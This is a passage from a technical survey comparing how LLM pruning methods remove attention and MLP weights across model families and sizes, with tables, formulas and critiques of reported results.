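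The likely reason is that E5-Mistral uses the hidden state of the last token as its vector, and information from earlier tokens can reach that token only through attention. In a case study, last-token retrievers could no longer separate relevant from irrelevant documents after losing attention sublayers, but largely could after losing MLP sublayers. Retrievers that average the hidden states of all tokens were less affected by losing attention, probably because averaging also gathers information from the whole text. Two retrievers could therefore differ in how much attention can be removed without much harm just because they compute the vector differently.

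Retraining changed the size of the effect but not its direction. When Mistral 7B was retrained after the removal, it lost 2.4 points from removing 16 attention sublayers and 0.8 points from removing 16 MLP sublayers. It still scored 53.2 with 24 of its 32 MLP sublayers removed.

The researchers then trained a mask over the neurons of the 16 MLP sublayers that remained in Mistral. Deeper sublayers lost more neurons, the opposite of PATCH's pattern in the small models. Both results come from learned masks, but the models and training objectives differ, and the retrieval mask on Mistral covered only the MLP.

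### Skipping sublayers token by token

A fixed mask treats every token alike. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SkipGPT*, instead placed a small router before every attention and MLP sublayer. The router multiplies a token's hidden state by a small matrix to get two scores, one for running the sublayer and one for skipping it. Training uses Gumbel noise and a straight-through estimator, as GroupMask does, and the model's weights stay frozen. The loss is

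$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + 8\,\lvert \mathcal{T} - r\rvert$$

where $r$ is the fraction of sublayer runs skipped, counted over all tokens and sublayers, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the target.

Zhao and colleagues trained routers for LLaMA-2 13B at five targets and tested them on 50 sentences from WikiText-2. The routers skipped attention more often than the MLP at every target. This agrees with the experiments that delete whole sublayers, but the budget has the same bias as in those experiments because it counts sublayers instead of weights.

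The routers left about a quarter of LLaMA-2 7B's weights unused for the average token and averaged 62.3% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for the full model and 57.1% when the same attention and MLP sublayers were removed for every token. Part of the routers' advantage may come from their training, because the fixed method only ranked the sublayers on 100 samples. Still, the result suggests that some sublayers are dispensable for many tokens but not all.

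The balance between attention and the MLP also shifted within a text. Zhao and colleagues skipped 45% of sublayer runs in LLaMA-2 13B on 50 texts cut to the model's maximum context length. As the context grew, the routers ran attention more often and the MLP less often. They suggest that the model first relies on the MLP to identify the kind of task, then needs attention to draw on the accumulated context. They have not tested this explanation, and two earlier studies found different trends. If the shift is general, short multiple-choice questions make attention look more dispensable than it would be in long documents.

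The earlier definition of redundancy specified a budget, a pattern and a dataset. These experiments show that it also needs to specify the length of the text and the output the model has to produce. PATCH's main result about attention is therefore limited to its test conditions. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, with frozen weights and general text of up to 4,096 tokens, pruning K and V tiles to 2:4 harmed next-token prediction more than pruning most MLP tiles did. This result held for all four seeds.

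## Why model families differ

PATCH left K almost whole in every model whose allocation Hourri and colleagues charted, while GroupMask removed at least three quarters of K from LLaMA-2 7B. The models come from different families, but the methods differ too:

| | PATCH | GroupMask |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a charted allocation | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, LLaMA-3.2 1B, Gemma-3 1B | LLaMA-2 7B |
| Pruning rate of K | zero or nearly zero | at least 77% |
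| Pruning rate of V | zero or nearly zero | about half or more |
| Pruning rate of Q | highest within attention | at least 77% |
| Pruning rate of O | moderate, at higher overall rates | at most half |
| Attention against the MLP | MLP loses more | attention 63%, MLP 43% |
| Query heads per key head | 7, 4 and 4 | 1 |
| MLP inner width / hidden state | 5.4, 4 and 6 | 2.7 |
| Overall pruning rate | 25%, 35%, 45% | 50% |
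| Most that one matrix can lose | 50% | 100% |
| One decision | halve a 128 × 128 tile or keep it whole | remove or keep 256 weights |
| Training objective | next-token error, plus a reward for keeping large weights | match the unpruned model's predictions |
| Training text | SlimPajama, 2.1 billion tokens | WikiText-2, at most 82 million tokens |

Both methods prune Q more than O. Their results differ for K and V, and on whether attention as a whole is pruned more than the MLP.

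### Differences in method

Most of the differences in method affect Q and K alike, so they can't easily explain why PATCH pruned Q and spared K. For example, the 50% ceiling applied to both, and PATCH could have pruned half of K but didn't.

PATCH's 50% ceiling affects how pruning is split between attention and the MLP. In each block of LLaMA-2 7B, GroupMask removed at least 9 million more weights from Q and K than that ceiling would allow. PATCH would have to remove those weights from other matrices, mostly in the MLP, so attention would look less redundant than it is.

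The overall pruning rate could also matter. Li and colleagues also trained masks for LLaMA-2 7B at 30% and 40% sparsity, but they chart only a 50% mask, so it is unclear whether Q and K are pruned most heavily from the start or only after the MLP weights that are easier to remove are gone.

PATCH's reward for keeping large weights may also have protected K. Retraining PATCH on Qwen-2.5 0.5B without that reward would take about 18 GPU-hours and would show whether K still remains intact.

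It is unknown whether the training text affects how masks spread the cut over the matrices. When Li and colleagues trained their masks on Alpaca instead of WikiText-2, average accuracy rose by 2.6 to 5.0 points on all five of their models, but they don't show whether the spread also changed.

The shape of the unit is another possible cause. In LLaMA-2 7B, a GroupMask group feeds a single coordinate of one key head, while a PATCH tile spans the full width of a head. Li and colleagues also trained masks with 128 × 128 groups, the same size as PATCH's tiles, but pruning removes all the weights in a group and only half the weights in a tile. They report accuracy for these masks but not allocations.

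### What sharing keys and values should cost

Grouped-query attention gives a reason to treat key weights differently from query weights. In the score that Ilin and Richtárik derived, removing a key weight carries a larger penalty when several query heads share it.

The same reasoning extends to V. Let $A^{(h)}$ be the attention coefficients of query head $h$, and hold them fixed. Removing the weight $(W_V)_{ij}$ from a value head changes coordinate $j$ of the output of every query head in the group $\mathcal{H}$. Before the O projection, the total squared change is

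$$(W_V)_{ij}^2\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big\lVert A^{(h)}X_{:,i}\big\rVert^2$$

In full multi-head attention, each value head serves one query head. When four query heads share a value head, the effects of removing a V weight add up across all four, so removing the average V weight should do about four times as much damage. Q and O weights have no such multiplier, because each serves a single head.

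If this is right, a mask should prune K and Q about equally in Llama-2 7B and prune K less than Q in the grouped-query models, as GroupMask and PATCH did. QK-Wanda shows the same trend within a single method. At 50% sparsity, it removed K and Q about equally in Llama-2 7B, though K lost more than Q in 30 of the 32 blocks. In Llama-2 70B, where eight query heads share each key head, it removed only 28% of K. Llama-3.1 8B, with four query heads per key head, falls in between, losing 35% of K and 54% of Q.

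A rough calculation shows that sharing is enough to produce gaps this large. Suppose the weights of Q and K follow the same bell curve and all heads are equally active. When four query heads share a key head, removing a K weight does four times as much harm, which halves the size below which the method removes it. If Q loses 54% of its weights, K then loses 29%. With eight query heads per key head, K would lose 20%. The actual K rates were higher, at 35% and 28%, so sharing alone would produce an even larger gap than the one observed.

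However, the QK-Wanda trend partly follows from the scoring formula, because the score for a key weight includes a sum over query heads. Only a mask trained on the model's own error can show whether the formula is right. QK-Wanda also gave worse perplexity than Wanda at 80% sparsity in the grouped-query Llama 3 models, where this explanation needs the formula to work.

Sharing key and value heads might also explain much of the difference between attention and the MLP. Suppose LLaMA-2 7B had four query heads per key head, and GroupMask kept K and V whole but pruned Q and O at the same rates as before. Attention would then lose at most 51% of its weights, about the model's average, instead of 63%.

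Sharing does not explain all of the results. PATCH pruned little of O at the lower overall rates, although O is not shared. GroupMask kept about 2.2 times as much of V as of K in LLaMA-2 7B, where no query heads share a value head. V therefore seems harder to prune than K even without sharing, so PATCH might have pruned little of V in any case.

Families with the same type of attention can also differ. LLaMA-2 7B and OPT-13B both use full multi-head attention, but Le and colleagues found that attention was more fragile than the MLP in LLaMA-2 7B and less fragile in OPT-13B.

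### LLaMA-2 against LLaMA-3.1 at the same size

Hourri and colleagues used SparseGPT to prune two models of nearly the same size from different families, LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3.1 8B. They applied the 2:4 pattern to every matrix in each model, and separately to the MLP matrices alone. The difference between the two results gives a rough estimate of the damage from pruning attention, as it did for the small models earlier.

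| | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query heads per key head | 1 | 4 |
| Perplexity, unpruned | 5.12 | 5.84 |
| Perplexity, MLP matrices at 2:4 | 8.36 | 11.37 |
| Perplexity, all matrices at 2:4 | 10.12 | 15.11 |
| Attention's share of the weights | 33% | 19% |
| Attention's share of the damage in log perplexity | 28% | 30% |
| Attention's share of the accuracy loss | 41% | 37% |

Attention accounted for about the same share of the damage in both models, but it holds a much smaller share of the weights in LLaMA-3.1 8B, which uses grouped-query attention. Dividing attention's share of the perplexity damage by its share of the weights gives 0.8 for LLaMA-2 7B and 1.6 for LLaMA-3.1 8B. For accuracy, the ratios are 1.2 and 1.9. By both measures, the average attention weight was therefore harder to remove without damage in LLaMA-3.1 8B.

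This is better evidence for a real difference between families than the contrast between PATCH and GroupMask, because the method and the pattern are the same and the models are close in size. But it doesn't isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, because LLaMA-3.1 8B also has a wider MLP, which could make each MLP weight less important, and Meta trained it on far more text.

SparseGPT's choice of weights could also distort the comparison. In the small models, attention looked much less fragile with MaskLLM's trained masks than with SparseGPT's. MaskLLM's masks for both larger models are public, so repeating the test with them would need no training.

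### Masks that could settle the question

Existing masks could do much to separate attention type from method and size:

| | Full multi-head attention | Grouped-query attention |
|---|---|---|
| PATCH | LLaMA-2 7B: mask released, allocation not charted | Small models: K and V stay whole. LLaMA-3.1 8B: mask released, allocation not charted |
| GroupMask | LLaMA-2 7B: Q and K lose most | LLaMA-3 8B, Qwen3-8B: masks trained, allocation not charted |

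GroupMask's masks for LLaMA-3 8B and Qwen3-8B would test the explanation most directly. If sharing makes removing K more harmful, GroupMask should keep a much larger fraction of K than of Q in these models, instead of nearly equal fractions as in LLaMA-2 7B. If PATCH spared K only because of its method or the small size of its models, GroupMask should again prune K and Q about equally.

Hourri and colleagues released their pruned models as arrays of zeros and ones, so anyone can count the zeros in each matrix. The 25% masks for LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3.1 8B would be the most informative, because the 50% ceiling constrains them least and PATCH used the same settings for both models.

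Neither comparison would fully separate the effect of grouping from other differences between families. A controlled experiment would convert one model to grouped-query attention, as Ainslie and colleagues did with T5. Researchers could average the key and value heads of LLaMA-2 7B within each group, train the converted model a little further, and then train masks for both versions. The two versions would differ in attention type but have the same MLP width and original training text. The extra training could change which weights are dispensable, so the full multi-head version would need the same number of additional steps.

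Methods that remove heads are less useful for this question. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) handles grouped-query models by removing a key-value head together with all its query heads, so Q and K always lose the same fraction of their weights. Each removal also takes out more weights when the group is larger, with 5.2 million in LLaMA-3.1 8B and 2.1 million in LLaMA-2 7B.

### Learned sublayer masks on Llama and Qwen

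Llama and Qwen models can differ even when both use grouped-query attention. In *IG-Pruning*, Qiao, Zhang and Feng (2025) trained masks over whole attention and MLP sublayers in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which both have four query heads per key head.

Their method first sorts texts into 16 clusters by meaning, using a small model that turns each text into a vector. It then trains a separate mask for each cluster on 1,000 texts, with the model's weights frozen. When the model runs, each input gets the mask of the nearest cluster. The mask value for a sublayer comes from a trainable number $\alpha$ and a random number $u$ between 0 and 1:

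$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac1\beta\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\right),\qquad z = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a fixed temperature. The formula stretches $s$ slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips it, so $z$ can be exactly 0 or 1 during training. A penalty pushes the fraction of skipped sublayers towards the target.

In Llama-3-8B, the masks skipped attention more often than the MLP, especially in the middle blocks. In Qwen3-8B they also skipped attention more often, but the difference was smaller and the skipped attention sublayers were scattered, with no long runs. Qiao and colleagues saw these patterns at several sparsity levels.

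The operation counts for Llama-3-8B imply that the masks skipped 14 attention sublayers before any MLP sublayer, and 16 attention and 8 MLP sublayers at 37.5% sparsity. Each of the first 14 skipped sublayers saved about 0.14 trillion operations, while some of the later ones saved 0.72 trillion. The larger saving is about 5.2 times the smaller, which matches the ratio of the MLP's weights to those of Q and O together. K and V don't count towards the saving because the method still computes the keys and values of a skipped attention sublayer, which later tokens may need.

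This order is not evidence that attention is more redundant per weight, since the budget again counts sublayers instead of weights. The comparison with Qwen3-8B is more useful because both models had the same budget. With a quarter of the sublayers skipped, they also kept similar shares of their average accuracy, 87% for Llama-3-8B and 86% for Qwen3-8B.

Tropeano and colleagues' deletions suggest the same thing, since accuracy on ARC-Easy started to fall earlier in the Qwen models. Attention seems harder to spare in Qwen3 than in Llama-3, and grouping can't explain the difference.

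### Where the similar blocks are

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, found another difference between the two families. They compared the hidden states entering each pair of blocks, using cosine similarity averaged over the tokens of 128 texts. A score summarises the result for a whole model:

$$\text{RLS} = -\log_2 \bar S$$

where $\bar S$ is the average similarity over all pairs of blocks. Their scores correspond to an average similarity of 0.45 in Llama-3.1 8B, 0.52 in OLMo-3 7B, 0.53 in Mistral-Nemo 12B, 0.62 in Qwen3-8B and 0.64 in Qwen3-14B. In the Qwen models, even distant blocks receive fairly similar hidden states. In the others, similar blocks are mostly close together.

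The LoRP method groups similar blocks into clusters and removes whole blocks from them. When set to remove seven blocks, it removed blocks 10 and 22 to 27 from Llama-3.1 8B, and blocks 3, 11, 20 and 29 to 32 from Qwen3-8B. The selection did not change with the amount or length of the calibration text, or with a switch from C4 to WikiText-2.

Part of the scatter in Qwen comes from the procedure, which starts by cutting one block from each cluster. It uses four clusters for Qwen3-8B and two for Llama-3.1 8B, so Qwen's cuts have to spread out more. The effect of spreading the cuts is a better test of how the models differ. When Yun and colleagues removed seven blocks, including that first step reduced the rise in log perplexity on C4 by 56% in Qwen3-8B and by 25% in Llama-3.1 8B, compared with a version without it.

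Yun and colleagues point out that two blocks with similar hidden states don't necessarily do the same job. They don't know why the families differ, but they list normalisation, residual scaling, the ratio of depth to width and the training recipe as possible causes. They say only controlled pretraining experiments could separate these. LoRP removes whole blocks, so it doesn't show whether the redundancy is in attention or the MLP, but its scattered cuts in Qwen match the scattered attention masks that Qiao and colleagues found.

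The training objective may also matter. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the same pruning to Llama-3.1 8B and LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In Llama-3.1 8B, either pruning all blocks at the same rate or pruning the deep blocks more heavily worked best, depending on the task. In LLaDA-8B, pruning the deep blocks more heavily clearly beat pruning the early blocks more heavily only on question answering at 70% sparsity.

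### Unequal rates that helped only LLaMA-2

If some families spread their redundancy more evenly over depth, unequal pruning rates should help them less. Jamshidi and Shvets (2026) reported such a pattern in *PALS*. They set each block's pruning rate using the 99th percentile of its activation sizes, the value that only 1% of activations exceed. Blocks with a high value lost fewer weights, but every rate stayed within five percentage points of the 50% target. They then used Wanda to choose which weights to remove.

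| Model | Unpruned perplexity | Equal rates | PALS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5.33 | 12.92 | 10.96 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 5.46 | 10.48 | 10.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.74 | 6.31 | 6.31 |

The paper suggests that the newer models may differ because they had more training text (about 15 trillion tokens for LLaMA-3 8B, against 2 trillion for LLaMA-2 7B), an attention design that spreads computation more evenly, or better training in general. Its experiments can't separate these explanations. The paper also describes LLaMA-3 as using standard multi-head attention, but LLaMA-3 uses grouped-query attention, as Mistral 7B does. So LLaMA-2 7B, the only model that gained, is also the only one with full multi-head attention.

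These data are too doubtful to support the grouped-query explanation, though they would fit it. Gao and colleagues report 6.92 for the same model, rule and sparsity, barely more than half of the 12.92 reported here. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports 6.25 for RIA, another one-shot rule based on weights and activations. PALS's improved result is therefore still much worse than others' results with equal rates. The order of the models is also unusual, since LLaMA-2 suffered less in Hourri and colleagues' Wanda runs at 45% sparsity. Perplexity in those runs rose from 5.12 to 6.36 in LLaMA-2 7B and from 5.84 to 8.24 in LLaMA-3.1 8B.

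The accuracy scores for LLaMA-2 7B look even stranger. Each method kept almost the same share of the unpruned model's score on all four tasks, with Wanda at 92%, PALS at 93% and pruning by weight size at 81%. Pruning usually hurts some tasks far more than others, as it did when PATCH pruned the same model. The PALS comparison is weak evidence that unequal rates help LLaMA-2 more than the newer families until someone repeats it with a normal baseline.

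## How the pattern changes with model size

A larger model might be able to lose a larger fraction of its weights, and several studies have measured how much models of different sizes can lose. There is much less evidence on whether the balance of removed weights between attention and the MLP changes with size, because testing this requires running a method that can choose between the two on at least two models from the same family.

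### Larger models are not scaled copies

In most families the blocks change shape as the models grow, so a comparison of sizes is also a comparison of shapes. These figures follow from the models' published dimensions:

| Model | Blocks | MLP inner width / hidden state | Query heads per key head | K and V's share of a block | MLP's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 32 | 2.7 | 1 | 17% | 67% |
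| LLaMA-2 13B | 40 | 2.7 | 1 | 17% | 67% |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 16 | 4.0 | 4 | 3.4% | 83% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 28 | 2.7 | 3 | 6.3% | 75% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 32 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.8% | 81% |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 80 | 3.5 | 8 | 2.0% | 82% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 3.8 | 4 | 5.2% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 3.0 | 4 | 4.3% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 3.4 | 5 | 3.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 5.0 | 8 | 2.2% | 81% |

All the LLaMA-3 and Qwen3 models here have eight key heads, while their query heads range from 24 to 64, so K and V are smallest relative to the block in the largest models. The MLP's share of a block doesn't follow model size in LLaMA-3 or Qwen-2.5. In LLaMA-3 it is 83% at 1B and 75% at 3B, and in Qwen-2.5 it is 87% at 7B and 77% at 14B.

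LLaMA-2 7B and 13B make the cleanest pair. The larger model is wider and deeper, but its blocks have almost exactly the same proportions.

### Deleting sublayers by search

Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *BlockPruner*, pruned three such pairs of models by deleting whole attention and MLP sublayers. Their method deletes each remaining sublayer in turn, measures the model's perplexity on 256 Alpaca samples, and puts the sublayer back. It then permanently removes the sublayer whose deletion gave the lowest perplexity and repeats the process on the smaller model. For Llama-2 7B, the first round takes 64 measurements. The whole search took 45 minutes on that model and almost two and a half hours on Llama-2 13B.

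The repeated measurement matters because removing one sublayer changes how important the others are. When Zhong and colleagues measured every sublayer once and removed the lowest-ranked ones together, the pruned Llama-2 7B scored 55.9% instead of 60.2%, and Qwen1.5-14B scored 40.8% instead of 60.5%. A single ranking would lead to lower scores like these if some sublayers duplicate each other.

In every pair the larger model lost less, even though the search removed slightly more of it:

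| Model | Weights removed | Average accuracy, unpruned | Points lost | Rise in log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.0% | 69.0% | 8.8 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2 13B | 25.1% | 71.7% | 7.2 | 0.51 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 22.5% | 66.7% | 10.7 | 0.93 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 24.2% | 69.3% | 9.8 | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 21.8% | 65.5% | 10.8 | 0.95 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 23.7% | 69.1% | 8.6 | 0.74 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that larger models contain more redundant sublayers, and suggest that insufficient training may be one cause. Depth could also explain part of the difference. Llama-2 13B has 80 sublayers, compared with 64 in Llama-2 7B, and each is a smaller share of the model, so the search can prune more precisely. Zhong and colleagues lacked the computing budget to test models larger than 14B.

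Masks trained with PATCH show the same trend in LLaMA-2 7B and 13B. At 25% sparsity the 7B model lost 3.0 points of average accuracy and the 13B model lost 2.1. At 45% the losses were 5.6 and 5.1 points. The comparison is biased against the 13B model, because Hourri and colleagues had to use weaker 2:4 patterns for it. The two models differed most on MMLU, the knowledge test. At 45% sparsity the 7B model lost 86% of its lead over random guessing, and the 13B model lost 38%.

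### Learned masks from 4B to 32B

Huang and colleagues tested DDP, which removes whole heads and MLP neurons, on four Qwen3 models, the widest size range for learned masks. They averaged accuracy over nine tasks, on which guessing would score about 36%.

| Model | Unpruned accuracy | Points lost at 20% | Points lost at 50% | Lead over guessing lost at 50% | Rise in log perplexity at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
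| Qwen3-4B | 65.4% | 2.4 | 17.8 | 60% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% | 2.2 | 16.2 | 50% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.6% | 0.9 | 13.1 | 36% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.1% | 1.0 | 5.6 | 15% | 0.25 |

Accuracy with 50% of the heads and neurons removed improves with each increase in model size, which Huang and colleagues interpret as much higher redundancy in larger models. Perplexity does not follow the same pattern, since it rose less for the 4B model than for the 8B and 14B models. But the 4B model's baseline is odd, because removing 20% of its heads and neurons lowered its perplexity from 13.67 to 11.71. Pruning can still hurt larger models on some tasks. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 58.3% to 37.8%, losing more than half of its lead over guessing.

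By far the biggest improvement comes between 14B and 32B. Both models have the same hidden size, and the extra weights of the 32B model are in its 24 more blocks, wider MLPs and larger number of heads per block. The mask chooses among 1,600 heads in the 14B model and 4,096 in the 32B model. Greater size in this family therefore partly means more depth and more units to choose from, and a model that grew only in width might not gain as much.

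Among the older LLaMA models, the larger one also had no advantage when few weights were removed. At 20% sparsity, LLaMA-7B lost 1.8 points and LLaMA-13B lost 1.9. At 50%, LLaMA-13B lost less, 6.7 points compared with 9.9 for LLaMA-7B.

### A check with single weights

LEAP's results don't fit a simple rule that larger models can lose more of their weights. Comparing the results by model size depends on the relabelling inferred earlier, which Mozaffari and colleagues have not confirmed. Guessing would score 33% on the six tasks.

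| Model, as inferred | Label in the LEAP paper | Points lost at 50% | Points lost at 60% | Lead over guessing lost at 60%, LEAP | Same, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | Gemma-3 1B | 4.3 | 6.7 | 42% | 97% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | LLaMA-3.2 1B | 3.5 | 7.6 | 31% | 78% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | LLaMA-3.1 8B | 6.2 | 9.4 | 31% | 61% |

At 60% sparsity, larger models lose more percentage points of accuracy. With the printed labels, before relabelling, the losses are 7.6, 7.0 and 9.4 points for the 1B, 3B and 8B models, so the 8B model still loses the most. But a model that scores 49% has less accuracy to lose than one that scores 64%. As a fraction of accuracy above chance, the 1B model loses the most, and the 3B and 8B models tie.

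Wanda shows a much steeper trend on the same three models, losing nearly the whole lead at 1B and 61% of it at 8B. Training the mask therefore helped the small models most. If that holds elsewhere, tests with scoring rules overstate how much more redundant large models are, because the rules fail on small ones. Scoring rules can also fail on large models. QK-Wanda did better than Wanda on Llama-2-70B but far worse on Llama-3.1-70B.

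LEAP may also understate how many weights the 8B model can lose. Mozaffari and colleagues tuned its settings on their smallest model and reused them, with the same 2,000 training steps, on the 8B model, which has many times as many scores to train. Meta made LLaMA-3.2 1B and 3B by pruning LLaMA-3.1 8B and training the result further, which should have left less to remove from the small models and biased the comparison the other way. Results from three models with this history aren't enough to determine whether redundancy grows with size, but they show that it need not grow steadily when the method removes single weights.

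### Does the balance shift?

Zhong and colleagues also restricted their search to one kind of sublayer at a time in Llama-2 7B and 13B. Up to a pruning ratio of about 17%, deleting only attention reduced performance less than deleting only MLPs, and matched the unrestricted search. Past that point, deleting more attention made performance drop sharply, though the drop came at a higher pruning ratio in the 13B model.

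Their ratio counts weights, so this is a fairer test than counting sublayers. In Llama-2 7B, 17% of the weights is about 17 of the 32 attention sublayers, or eight to nine MLP sublayers. The results of later deletions by He and colleagues agree for Llama-2 13B, but not for Mistral 7B or for large cuts in Llama-2 70B. Both of those models share key heads. The 17% figure could not carry over to LLaMA-3 8B, because all of its attention sublayers together hold about 17% of its parameters.

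The unrestricted search removed only attention at first and then began to mix in MLPs. It ignores the sublayers' sizes, which favours cutting attention, but the bias is the same in both Llama-2 models and should not distort a comparison between them. Zhong and colleagues report that the 13B model gave up more attention sublayers than the 7B model at a 30% ratio, after 28 and 22 deletions respectively. Given the sizes of the sublayers, only one split fits each total:

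| Model | Attention sublayers removed | MLP sublayers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 (44%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| Llama-2 13B | 19 of 40 (48%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |

The 13B model lost five more attention sublayers than the 7B model, but it also started with eight more. At the 7B model's rates, it would have lost 17 or 18 attention sublayers and 10 MLPs. The shift towards attention is therefore one or two sublayers, and a different calibration sample could produce or erase a difference that small.

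Other experiments with deleted attention suggest a larger effect, though not consistently. When He and colleagues removed half of the attention sublayers, performance fell far more in Llama-3 8B than in Llama-3 70B. In the retrieval study described earlier, removing 16 attention sublayers lowered the score of Qwen-2.5 1.5B by about three times as many points as that of the 7B model, while removing 16 MLPs lowered both scores by nearly the same amount. Those two Qwen models have the same number of blocks and nearly the same proportions, so the result is fairly good evidence that removing attention does less harm in larger models, at least for search. But Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which also have equal depth, did about equally badly on school science questions after losing 16 attention sublayers.

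Learned masks add little on this point. DDP prunes heads and neurons at equal rates, so its Qwen3 masks can't show a shift between attention and the MLPs. Huang and colleagues also pruned two mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with many small ones and send every token to a few of them, but they left attention whole. An easy way to look for a shift would be to compare, matrix by matrix, the 25% masks that Hourri and colleagues released for LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, because the two models' blocks have the same proportions and the masks could keep more of either sublayer. The different 2:4 patterns inside the tiles would still be a confound.
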